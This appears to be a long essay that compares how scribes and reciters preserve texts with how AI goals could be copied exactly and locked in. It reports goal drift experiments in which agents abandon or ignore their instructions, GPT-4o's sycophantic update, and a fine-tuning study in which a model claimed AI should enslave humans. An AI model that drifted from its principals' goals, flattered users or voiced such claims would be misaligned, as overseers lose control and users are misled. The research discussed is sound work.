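This also bears on whether the two schools need separate theories. In *Cultural attraction, "standard" cultural evolution, and language*, Acerbi finds it useful to treat the most faithfully preserved parts of culture as ordinary evolutionary systems, while the cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips wants one theory for all of culture. Alphabets support both positions, because a scholar can safely ignore how scribes form their letters when tracing a text's history, but has to consider it when explaining why the text lasted.

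### Corrections above the level of letters

Readers know more than the alphabet, so they can also correct words, phrases and instructions. In Dennett's example, Molly copies Tommy's word as "separate" because she knows how to spell it. Sally sees "separate butt equal" and writes "separate but equal", although every word she saw is in the dictionary. A cook copying a recipe that says to separate three eggs and beat the yolks into stiff white cones will change "yolks" to "whites".

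These corrections remove errors that copying letter by letter would preserve. If a scribe misreads the h in "house" as an n, the next scribe will see that "nouse" is not a word and repair it. The same mistake turns "hot" into "not", and only someone who follows the meaning of the sentence can notice the error. After enough copying, the errors that remain are therefore mostly ones that make sense.

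Corrections based on meaning are also riskier. Anyone who recognises a badly formed h as an h is almost certainly right. But Molly might be copying a story in which a child misspells the word on purpose, and "separate butt equal" might be a joke. In those cases Billy, who understands less, would make the better copy. Many medieval scribes introduced mistakes by making corrections based on meaning.

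Dennett says that cells correct DNA only at the lowest level, as a spell checker does, whereas people respond to norms at many levels. *The Memetic Mind, Not* objects that this comparison mixes copying DNA with using it to build a protein or fight off an infection. The post would likewise separate the features of a text that anyone can observe from the mental activity they set off in a reader. This distinction seems useful. Spelling fairly clearly belongs to the first category and a cook's understanding of egg whites to the second, which can change while every letter stays the same.

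Sounds can work like letters. *Comment on Grabarczyk* (Dennett, 2019) claims that speakers correct one another's pronunciation towards shared norms, which turns the sounds of a language into distinct units that people can transmit accurately. However, these norms change slowly, and isolated groups of speakers may end up unable to understand each other. Acerbi adds that people replace the words they use most, such as those for low numbers, more slowly than others, which is why English "one", French "un" and Italian "uno" still resemble one another. A community can therefore keep the wording of an old text while its own language gradually moves away from it.

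### Vedic reciters and Hebrew scribes

Some reciters keep a text stable without writing. For well over two thousand years, students have learned the Vedas, Hindu scriptures in an early form of Sanskrit, by heart from teachers. Many can recite long passages that they don't understand. To guard against mistakes, they also learn the text in patterns. In one, they recite the words in overlapping pairs, the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. Every word except the first and last comes up twice, with different neighbours, so a slip in one pair will usually clash with the next. Other patterns repeat the pairs in reverse order. The patterns don't make sense as sentences, so students can't fill a gap by guessing what the text ought to say.

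The repetition corrects errors, much as redundancy does in a computer file. The recitation also preserves a system of pitch accents that later Sanskrit lost. Students could not have supplied those accents from their everyday speech, so careful copying must explain why they survived. It is harder to say how accurate the copying has been, because nobody can listen to an ancient reciter, and agreement between schools in distant parts of India shows only how little they have diverged since they separated. Some schools pronounce certain sounds differently.

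The Great Isaiah Scroll, one of the Dead Sea Scrolls, provides a physical check on how faithfully Hebrew scripture was copied. It is about a thousand years older than the medieval manuscripts on which modern Hebrew Bibles rely, and it contains recognisably the same book. The two texts differ in a great many details, most of them spellings, though some differences change the wording. The scroll often includes extra letters to indicate vowels, which would have helped its readers. Whoever introduced them treated the words as fixed and the spelling as adjustable, as Molly did.

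These differences do not give a rate of copying error, because the medieval text does not descend from this scroll. Some changes happened on the line that led to the scroll and others on the line that led to the medieval manuscripts. A second Isaiah scroll from the same cave is much closer to the medieval wording, which suggests that more and less exact copies were in use at the same time. Later Hebrew scribes recorded how often unusual spellings occurred, so that a wrong total would reveal a mistake.

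Scholars can reconstruct the family tree of a set of manuscripts because scribes copy mistakes. If several manuscripts share an error that two scribes are unlikely to make independently, they probably descend from one copy that contained it. Matthew Spencer and colleagues tested this by having volunteers copy a text by hand in a known order. They applied the methods biologists use to work out how species are related, and recovered the true tree fairly well. The method would fail if scribes rebuilt each text from what they already knew, because shared mistakes would disappear or turn up independently.

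### The same story, read two ways

Fixed wording does not determine what readers understand by it. The best-known experiment on this concerns ideas of God. Christian, Jewish and Muslim teaching describes God as unlimited by space or physical laws, but many scriptures and everyday stories describe God seeing, listening and moving. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) asked whether people keep the abstract doctrine in mind when they hear such stories.

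In the first study, students filled in a questionnaire about God's properties. They were from many religions, and a good number were atheists or agnostics, so they were asked to answer as if God exists. Of the 18 whose answers counted, 17 agreed that God can read minds, knows everything and can do several mental activities at once.

The students also listened to eight recorded stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy caught between rocks in a river starts to pray while God is answering another prayer elsewhere, and "before long" God moves a rock and frees him. After each story, the students answered a few unrelated questions and then had about two seconds to say whether each of several statements had been in the story. Of the 66 statements, 44 concerned basic facts. The other 22, none of which had been in the stories, attributed some human limitation to God, for example that God had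 just finished answering another prayer when he helped the boy.

The students were right about 86 per cent of the basic statements but only 39 per cent of the statements about God. About six times out of ten, they wrongly remembered God as having a human limitation, although nearly all of them had denied such limitations in the questionnaire.

To test whether the stories would make any character seem human, Barrett and Keil gave another group the same stories about Uncomp, an imaginary supercomputer with sensors covering the whole earth and no central location. Accuracy rose to 49 per cent. A third group answered questions about their beliefs before hearing the stories about God, and scored 47 per cent. Both gains were statistically significant but fairly small, and the groups had only 15 people each. Some students remembered Uncomp moving, although nearly all of them had just passed a quiz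 on its description.

The second study is more relevant to written texts because its participants had the stories in front of them and could take as long as they liked, so any mistakes came from how they read the words. The table shows each person's accuracy on the statements about the main character as a percentage of their accuracy on the basic facts.

| Main character of the stories | Adjusted accuracy |
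|---|---|
| Superman | 46.1 |
| God, whom readers were to think of as "radically different from a human" | 55.9 |
| God | 62.2 |
| God, after readers had rated God's properties | 76.6 |
| Three invented beings with God-like powers and written descriptions | 92.5 |

The students who simply read about God were not significantly more accurate than those in the first study, who had relied on memory. Telling readers that God was radically unlike a human did not improve their accuracy either. Yet readers made few such mistakes about the invented beings, so the mistakes about God were not an unavoidable result of the wording.

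In the third study, 13 students rewrote four of the stories in their own words. Half of the 52 versions added human limitations, such as "The noise was so loud God couldn't hear the birds". Only two added details that made God less human. If each new teller had worked from the last version and nobody had removed the additions, about 94 per cent of the stories would have gained a human limitation after four retellings. But Barrett and Keil did not have students retell each other's versions, so this is only an indication of how quickly an oral tradition could change.

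### How much the experiment shows

The correct answer to every statement about God was "no", so students who tended to say yes under time pressure would have done badly on them. Barrett and Keil reply that accuracy on the two sets of statements was hardly correlated. The third study is a better reply to this objection, because nobody in it was responding to prompts.

The wording of the stories is a more serious problem. In one, God listens to two birds, a jet lands, and God "listened to the jet until it turned off its engines". A reader would naturally infer that God stopped hearing the birds. The readers with the invented beings showed that people can resist this inference, but they could consult a list of the beings' powers while they answered, whereas the readers who had rated God's properties could consult only their own ratings. Part of the gap between 77 and 92 per cent may therefore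 be due to the first group's better reference material rather than to a more human idea of God.

The samples were also small and mixed, and Barrett and Keil saw no obvious difference between theists and others. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people process stories than about what devout people believe. Barrett and Keil think people probably have two ideas of God that they use in different settings, though they allow that for some people the doctrine may be only a set of words for formal occasions.

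A later review of research in several branches of psychology and neuroscience also supports this. Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2016) conclude that adults clearly separate God's mind from human minds when asked directly, but much less in their implicit responses. Children's ideas about God often match adults' implicit responses. If so, the idea of a human-like God arises anew in each generation, before people learn the doctrine, even where the doctrine's wording never changes.

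Attraction theorists have an explanation for this. In their view, as Acerbi and Mesoudi describe it, successful gods mostly fit ordinary expectations about minds, since they get jealous and notice what people do, but break a few, for example by being immortal. Barrett and Keil point out that the God of the theologians fits this pattern poorly, because doctrine places God outside the category of beings to which those expectations apply. Readers who have to follow a story quickly may then fall back on the nearest familiar category, which is a person. Worship practices may also make some difference, as Barrett and VanOrman found that Christians who use images in worship gave God more human characteristics than those who do not.

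### Where the text stops and the reader begins

The rule that Griffiths and Kalish used for learners can also describe reading. A reader's odds between two interpretations after reading a text are their earlier odds multiplied by how many times better the text fits one than the other. The story of the boy in the river is hardly compatible with God ignoring him, so readers of any period will reject that interpretation. But the story fits about equally well with God finishing the other prayer first and with God answering both at once. Readers who start out favouring the first by seven to three will still favour it by seven to three afterwards. Rereading the story won't change this, because the same words are not new evidence. Readers a few centuries later who start out favouring the second by four to one would still favour it by four to one after reading the same sentence.

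In an oral chain, what the first teller said has less and less influence, and in Griffiths and Kalish's model the tradition eventually reflects only the learners' prior. A fixed text prevents this because every reader goes back to the same words, rather than to a version with earlier readers' additions. The words continue to rule out the same interpretations over the generations.

Fixed wording preserves a text's meaning only as long as readers understand the words in the same way. The King James Bible of 1611 uses "meat" for food in general, and its "meat offering" consists of flour and oil. Printers have kept the phrase for four centuries, but someone who knows only modern English will picture an animal. Exact copying could not prevent this, because the language changed. The wording limits what readers can reasonably take a text to mean, but they supply the rest from their own language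 and expectations. An AI system must do the same when it works from a written specification.

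## Exact digital copying of AI goals

Readers of the King James Bible can't ask its translators what they meant by "meat". If one of the translators had been preserved with his mind intact, readers could ask him about that and about matters he never wrote down. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI will make something like this possible for goals.

### Preserving the reader with the text

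At first, people could preserve values only by passing them from one generation to the next, with errors along the way. Writing helped a great deal, and the people who wrote the Bible influence the present far more than people who lived before writing. But written records contain too little for people to settle new cases. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the Bible's writers recorded too few of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies create.

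A preserved mind would hold much more than a written document. An institution's founders could preserve a person's mind through *whole-brain emulation*, a computer simulation of the brain detailed enough to think as that person would. If that proves too difficult, they could preserve an AI system instead. Before storing it, they could discuss with it at length how their principles apply to unusual cases, and give it enough information about themselves to predict what they would have said about other cases. If they wanted to ban weapons of mass destruction forever, their successors could ask the stored system whether the ban covers a weapon that nobody had imagined at the founding, instead of arguing over the wording of a treaty.

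The King James Bible takes up about four megabytes as plain text, while an AI model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two million megabytes. Most of those weights have little to do with the model's goals, so the comparison shows how much detail a model can store but not how well it represents what people wanted.

Readers bring their own expectations to a fixed text, but a preserved mind would also keep the expectations it had when the founders stored it.

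### What the argument claims

Finnveden and colleagues assume that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't assume that it is much more intelligent than people or say that very stable institutions would be possible as soon as it arrives.

In "AGI and Lock-In", Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would let people preserve detailed goals without losing any information, and build institutions of AI systems that faithfully pursue those goals. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They consider the argument about preserving information solid, but are less certain that AI systems would go on pursuing the goals, because they can't rule out every possible source of value drift.

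These are claims about feasibility. Finnveden and colleagues discuss only briefly whether anyone is likely to build such an institution, and they don't argue that it would be good. Locking in bad values could be a catastrophe, while some stability might help protect basic human rights. They also don't think every goal could last this way, since some values rule out being locked in.

### Keeping a file intact

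A computer stores a goal as a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. Suppose a stored bit has a 0.01 probability of flipping in any year. If nobody checks it, the bit behaves like Henrich and Boyd's population in which everyone learns from one person, with u = 0.01. After a century, it has a 43 per cent chance of being wrong.

Now suppose an archive keeps three copies of the bit. Once a year, a program compares them and resets any copy that disagrees with the majority. The archive ends up with the wrong value only if at least two copies flip in the same year, which has probability

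3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The first term covers the three ways exactly two copies can flip, and the second covers all three flipping. More copies reduce the error much further.

| Copies | Probability of error in a year | Average wait for an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 2.9 million years |
| 9 | 0.000000012 | 82 million years |

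Each extra pair of copies divides the error by about 30, so an archive can make errors very rare without using an enormous amount of storage.

The yearly repair matters as much as the number of copies. If the archive kept nine copies but compared them only after a century, the majority would be wrong 34 per cent of the time. With yearly repairs, the chance of an error during that century is about one in 800,000. Gács (1986) makes a similar point about the information a computer holds temporarily while it calculates, which decays unless something actively maintains it.

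A useful file has many bits, and all of them need protection. With nine copies, a million-bit file would have about 12 errors after a thousand years at these rates. With fifteen copies, the chance of any error would be about 0.06 per cent.

Real hardware is far more reliable than this example. One estimate implies about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day in ordinary computer memory. Suppose an archive keeps a petabyte, enough for 500 models with a trillion weights each, for a billion years. With three copies and daily repairs, about two million bits would be wrong by the end. With five copies, the whole petabyte would have about a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving without an error. People or machines would have to supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware throughout.

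A fire or an earthquake could destroy every copy in a building at once, so the archive would also need copies in other places. Suppose it has five sites, each with one chance in a thousand of losing its data on any given day, and workers restore a lost copy within a day. The chance that all five sites fail on the same day within a billion years is about 0.04 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy information stored this way.

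### Codes that need less space

Keeping whole copies is simple but wasteful. A *Hamming code*, which many satellites use to protect their memory, adds only three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit records whether a different group of three data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one of the seven bits flips, some of the checks fail, and the pattern of failures shows which bit to correct. Three checks can pass or fail in eight ways, just enough to identify which of the seven bits flipped or show that none did. The overlapping word pairs of the Vedic reciters work on a similar principle.

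In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how little redundancy a code needs for reliable communication. His *noisy-channel theorem* applies to messages sent over an unreliable connection, and also to storage, which is like sending a message to the future. Every noisy channel has a capacity, the most information that each transmitted bit can reliably carry. Suitable codes can make the probability of error as small as desired at rates below capacity, provided they encode the message in long enough blocks, but no code can do this at rates above it.

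If a channel flips one bit in a hundred at random, its capacity is about 0.92 bits of information for every bit sent. A long message therefore needs only about 9 per cent extra space in principle, whereas sending nine copies takes 800 per cent extra. Long blocks help because the proportion of flipped bits becomes predictable. In a block of a million bits, almost exactly 1 per cent will flip, so a code only has to correct patterns of about that many errors. The theorem proves that good codes exist but not how to construct them. Engineers have since found codes that come very close to the limit.

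### Errors during computation

A stored goal has no effect until a computer runs the system that contains it, and the computer can also make mistakes. These mistakes may be worse than storage errors, because each step of a calculation uses the results of earlier steps.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) worked on this problem in his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He treated error as an essential part of how a machine works, as important to its design as its intended logic. He proposed carrying each signal on many lines at once and regularly bringing the lines back towards agreement.

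Finnveden and colleagues describe a simple way to correct hardware errors. An engineer divides a calculation into parts, runs each part several times on different hardware, and passes the most common result to the next part. The hardware that finds the most common result can also fail, so the engineer has to duplicate it too.

Longer calculations need only slightly more redundancy. If each extra pair of machines divides the error by about 30, as in the table, then a calculation a million times as long needs only about eight more machines at each step to be equally safe. In general, the hardware needed for each step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each machine must be fairly reliable to begin with, because a majority vote among very faulty machines doesn't help.

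These methods also require information to be stored as discrete values, so that a machine can restore a slightly damaged 1 to a 1, just as a scribe can recognize a badly formed h and copy it as a normal h. Finnveden and colleagues point out that almost all AI systems already run on discrete numbers.

### The same arithmetic as following the majority

An archive that repairs its copies by majority vote does the same calculation as Henrich and Boyd's conformist learners, but it gains far more accuracy because machines start with a much lower error rate. Following the majority cut the error rate about tenfold for learners who misread one person in five. When each copy has a 1 per cent chance of error, a vote among nine cuts the archive's error rate by a factor of about 800,000.

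Learners also make new mistakes every time they observe one another, so a population of conformists never agrees completely. The archive's program, by contrast, can read each copy almost perfectly and reset them all, so every year begins with nine identical copies.

Both need errors to be independent, so a shared fault can defeat an archive just as a shared bias defeats conformist learners. If a faulty update to the repair program changes every copy to the same wrong value about once in a thousand years, the archive will suffer an error about that often, whether it keeps three copies or three thousand. Finnveden and colleagues think that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults, but not for larger events such as a meteor hitting a computer. Storing copies far apart helps with meteors but not with a faulty program that every site runs, so it is safer to use different software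 at different sites as well.

### What the copying theory implies

If the trait in the Price equation is a measurable feature of the goals stored in a population of AI systems, the transmission term is zero when every copy is exact. With error correction, the term is not quite zero, but it is negligible for most purposes.

If AI goals were copied digitally, copying error would no longer limit how long a goal could last. The handaxes in Kempe and colleagues' experiment diverged within a few generations, whereas a computer file could be copied for a billion generations without changing.

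The selection term remains. If a company runs two systems with different goals and makes more copies of the one that customers prefer, that goal will become more common. But selection can only act on goals that already exist. Finnveden and colleagues note that biological viruses evolve partly because errors in copying their genes create variation, and digital error correction would remove nearly all variation of this kind. If all the systems have the same stored goal, selection can't make a different one more common.

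According to the copying theory, a stored goal should last until someone deletes it, stops copying it, or deliberately changes it. This prediction covers only the stored file, and the system's behavior could still change if it applies the goal differently in new situations.

### What a copy of the weights preserves

A model's weights, together with the program that runs them, determine how likely each possible response is to any given input. An exact copy therefore has the same dispositions as the original, including its knowledge, habits and flaws. Two copies can still answer the same question differently, because many systems choose among likely responses at random, but the odds of each answer are the same apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Preserving the whole system also requires keeping the software, the written instructions the system receives before it starts work,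 and any tools it relies on.

A copy of the weights preserves the intended goal only if the system had that goal in the first place. Error correction compares copies only with one another, so it can't detect that they all differ from what the founders intended. Suppose the founders wanted a system that protects people's health, but in training it learned to stop people complaining about their health. The two goals might lead to much the same behaviour for years, and the archive would perfectly preserve the wrong one.

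Asking more copies wouldn't reveal the mistake, because identical copies given the same question will tend to make the same error rather than independent ones. A vote among copies can correct corrupted bits, but it can't ensure that their goals match what the founders intended.

Getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their designers intend is known as the *alignment problem*. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had solved it, though they thought people probably could with enough time and effort. They say an easier version would be enough for their purposes, because the systems would not have to be more capable than humans. An institution that dominated the world could also ban competing systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods of checking its own. This second point would be little help to developers who still had rivals, and they will probably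 have to solve the problem first.

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that the AI's goals need not match the founders' values perfectly. Founders might prefer a single handover to a system that mostly shares their values over an imperfect handover to every new generation. By rough analogy with copying errors in artefacts, a single handover with an error of 10 per cent, followed by exact copying, would preserve the original about as well as ten successive copies with random errors of 3 per cent, and much better than a hundred such copies.

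The comparison makes exact copying look better than it is, because later generations might have corrected the founders' mistakes. Someone who inherits a custom can notice that it harms people and change it. That change is a transmission error, but many founders would welcome it if they understood the reason. Exact copying prevents good changes as well as bad ones. An error of 10 per cent in a goal could also matter much more than the same error in the width of a bowl, depending on which part of the goal is wrong.

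### How far present systems meet the assumption

Developers can already copy weights exactly. A model is stored as ordinary files, and a short digital fingerprint shows whether two copies are identical. Developers are much less able to ensure that the weights contain the goal they intended.

A model's specification and its weights are both stored goals in the sense used here, and computers can copy either perfectly, but the two do not always match. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, praised users' ideas excessively and agreed with them too readily, although OpenAI's published specification already told its models not to flatter users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and put part of the blame on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because computers copied the updated weights exactly, the flaw reached millions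 of users at once.

Exact copying also helped with the repair, because OpenAI could go back to an earlier version. Villagers who dislike how a folktale has changed can't restore their grandparents' version unless someone wrote it down. A saved copy of a system makes changes easier to undo, but someone still has to notice that the newer version is worse and have the power to replace it.

Training can also give a model dispositions that nobody specified. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. When the researchers then asked the model a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training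 examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

The researchers deliberately trained a model on bad examples, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong. It does show that developers can't tell what goal they have stored just from what they trained the model to do, so they have to test it. Exact copies make testing more useful, since what developers learn about one copy applies to all the others, but developers can test only a small fraction of the situations a system might meet over a thousand years.

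## How exactly copied goals can still be read differently

An AI system that works for centuries has to keep learning, and what it learns can change how it acts. Error correction doesn't prevent this. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it ensures a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but that a program running correctly on new data can still change in ways nobody predicted.

How serious this is depends on how the system stores its goal. Designers might be able to store it separately from what the system knows, for example as a formula that scores outcomes, so that learning new facts wouldn't change it. Human values seem instead to consist of many intuitions, rules of thumb and habits of thought, which a new experience or argument can shift. Finnveden and colleagues worry that AI systems' goals may turn out the same way. Current language models are some evidence for this,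 since the same weights hold both what a model knows and what it tends to pursue.

### Goals tied to old concepts

A goal written as a separate formula still has to refer to things in the world, and the system's ideas about those things can change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case it could no longer apply the formula.

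De Blanc's solution is to translate the old goal. For every state y in the new model, the agent works out the probability φ(x, y) that y corresponds to each state x in the old one. If U(x) is the value it gave to x, the new state gets the value

U′(y) = Σ φ(x, y) · U(x), summed over every old state x

The agent looks for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

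He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five cells. A computer search matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, the old second cell with the new second, and the old third with the new fourth. The new middle cell matched the two old inner cells about equally. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as we would hope.

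But if its goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would still make that cell worth 1 and would make the new middle cell worth about 0.5. Whoever set the goal never thought about a middle cell, so nobody can say whether that value is right. The search also settled on different translations depending on where it started, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs. Two exact copies of the agent that each ran the search once could end up with different goals.

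De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models. An agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because its inputs stay the same when its model changes. He rejects this because people want an agent to affect the world, and an agent whose goal refers only to a signal may tamper with it.

Medicine has faced a similar problem. Doctors could once treat death and a stopped heart as the same thing. Then ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. A rule from 1900 against taking organs from the living does not settle whether that patient is alive, even if the rule has been copied word for word.

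### The order of arguments

Finnveden and colleagues also suspect drift when a system's judgement depends on something the system itself would call irrelevant, such as the order in which it received the arguments.

Suppose the founders of an institution banned weapons of mass destruction, and someone later engineers a crop disease. A stored judge has to decide whether the ban covers it, and starts out undecided. The argument that the disease could starve a country multiplies the odds that the ban applies by four. The argument that the disease dies out within a season divides them by four. A judge who follows Bayes' rule ends up undecided after hearing both, whichever comes first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

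Now suppose the judge gives less weight to arguments against its current view, so that they change the odds by only a factor of two. A copy that hears about starvation first reaches odds of four to one in favour of applying the ban, then falls back to two to one. A copy that hears the other argument first ends up at two to one against, even though it has the same weights and has heard the same arguments.

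### Drift within a single task

Language models let us observe this kind of change, because a model's weights normally stay the same while it works and only the text it reads changes. That text includes its instructions, the messages it receives and its own earlier replies.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions that set a goal such as maximising profits. The models then received emails and news articles containing arguments for a competing goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, but no orders to switch. The researchers ran each test 20 times and scored drift from 0 (the model invested as it did without the pressure) to 1 (it abandoned the goal completely). When the instructions only stated the goal, models told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 steps, and those told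 to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the models to ignore everything except their goal greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder test, the models had to pursue profits temporarily and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. In 240 runs, some with 64 such steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, though it was sometimes slow to sell shares it already held.

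To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instructions probably wasn't the main reason. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. The models seem to continue whatever pattern they find in their own record. Arike and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

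Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They then let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it drifted, and a newer model took over for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, now moved further away from it. Some models that reason before answering appeared to recognise the right goal but still struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift in all the fund tests. In a second simulation, where the models ordered a queue of hospital patients, most of them recovered from the bad start.

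A model's record of earlier actions can also outweigh a change in its instructions. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote their instructions to tell them to cut emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without its reasoning mode, consistently kept maximising profits.

Over longer tasks, the record itself changes, because software often replaces older parts with a summary when the whole grows too long for the model to read. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes this compression as a cause of goal drift. The model is then an exact copy that relies on a retelling, like the participants in Bartlett's chains. But a shortage of memory can't explain every failure. In a simulated vending-machine business covered by the survey, every model had some runs that broke down and rarely recovered, with no clear link to how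 full its memory was.

### Drift with a direction

Drift can be stronger in one direction than another, which we would not expect if it were random. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on sequences of 12 programming tasks, with ten runs of each experiment. An instruction file told the model to favour one value over another, such as speed over security, while comments in the code favoured the opposite. When GPT-5 mini's instructions favoured speed, it followed them at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking them in every run. When its instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it drifted little.

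GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to drift towards security or privacy, though not in every test. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way on privacy, leaving personal data in its output when comments said the data was useful. In terms of attraction theory, training gave each model its own attractors, and the comments moved it towards them. The study is small, and Saebo and colleagues admit they had to contrive the instructions to force a choice between two options.

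It is also debatable whether all of this is bad. In one test, the instructions told the model to write passwords directly into the source code, which a careful engineer would refuse to do. Whether a founder would call that refusal drift or be pleased by it depends on whether they wanted exact obedience or good engineering.

### Several readers of one specification

The models in these experiments had simple goals. Developers' specifications are long documents whose many principles can conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two reasonable values. For example, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will halve costs, with no caveats. They gave the requests to 12 models from four companies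 and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. In more than 70,000 cases, the models' answers diverged widely.

Differences between companies are unsurprising, since they train their models differently. A second test more directly examines how far a text determines how it is read. Zhang and colleagues gave three models the whole of OpenAI's specification and asked them whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48 per cent of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 37 per cent and o3 with 36 per cent. Each pair of models agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of the responses. If they had flagged the same shares at random, they would have agreed on a little over half.

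The researchers found that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the specification rather than oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 judged this compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be accurate. In another case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the refusal compliant because the specification allows a model to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed because the specification lets users transform their own material.

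The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so judges would presumably agree more often about ordinary ones. But a long-lived institution would need its judges to settle the hard cases. The three judges had identical text but different weights, so their disagreement supports the proposal to preserve a reader along with the text.

### Calling back an unchanged judge

An institution that had stored its original system could start an untouched copy, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, whenever it faced a new kind of case or an important decision.

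A simple model shows the advantage of starting afresh. Suppose that each year of experience gives a system a 1 per cent chance of shifting from its original interpretation of a rule to another one, and a 0.1 per cent chance of shifting back. After a century without a reset, the chance that it still holds the original interpretation is about 39 per cent. A copy that starts afresh every year has a 99 per cent chance of holding it at the end of any year, however many have passed, because each reset discards earlier changes.

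The drawback is that the fresh judge knows nothing about what has happened since the founders stored it. Someone has to brief it, and after a thousand years the briefing will be long. The judge may then change its mind because of what it has to learn, or because of how someone else has summarised the events. If systems that have drifted write the briefing, they can pass their drift on to the judge. Menon and colleagues' newer models were in a similar position when they took over a fund that another model had mismanaged. There may also be a moral objection. Finnveden and colleagues say that some of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AI systems might also have interests that matter.

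To reduce the influence of any one briefing, the institution could start many copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and let them compare their conclusions. In the crop disease example, about half the copies would reach each conclusion, which would at least reveal that the order had determined the result. This takes more computing, and Finnveden and colleagues expect it to reduce arbitrariness without removing it. They don't discuss a drawback of letting the copies talk, which is that once the copies have persuaded one another, their agreement is weaker evidence that the conclusion is right.

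Another safeguard is for less-informed copies to check better-informed ones. If a copy that has read everything reaches a conclusion that would appal the original, a copy that knows only a fair summary might notice. But good decisions often sound terrible in summary. A judge who had never heard of vaccines might be horrified to learn that its better-informed copy wanted to inject healthy children with material from a disease. Finnveden and colleagues therefore say that the institution would need a strict definition of a fair summary, or checkers that object only when they are very sure. Checkers that object too readily would block real learning, while checkers that object only when very sure would miss small shifts. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how current agents drift gradually through actions that each look reasonable, which makes the drift hard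 for a supervisor to catch as it happens.

As a last resort, an institution could refuse to consider whatever causes trouble. It could train weak AI systems to recognise disturbing arguments and keep them away from the others, and choose a safe but second-best option when it had to act. It could stop research in philosophy, or in the extreme halt all technological and social change so that its judges never met an unfamiliar case. Attraction theory suggests that this would work better than the other remedies, because it keeps both the judges' minds and their surroundings constant. It would also sacrifice the most. The institution would never find out if its founders had been wrong, and Finnveden and colleagues note that without new technology it might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

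### What a vote among copies can't remove

Finnveden and colleagues also propose eliminating random drift by majority vote among judges. As with stored files, this works only to the extent that the judges' errors are independent.

Suppose nine judges each get 20 per cent of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, at least five of them will be wrong in about 2 per cent of cases. If the judges are identical and all fail on the same cases, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, as often as one judge. The table shows the majority's error rate between these extremes, when some cases mislead every judge and the remaining errors are independent. Each judge is still wrong 20 per cent of the time overall.

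| Cases that mislead every judge | Majority of 9 is wrong | Majority of 99 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | Almost never |
| 5% | 6% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

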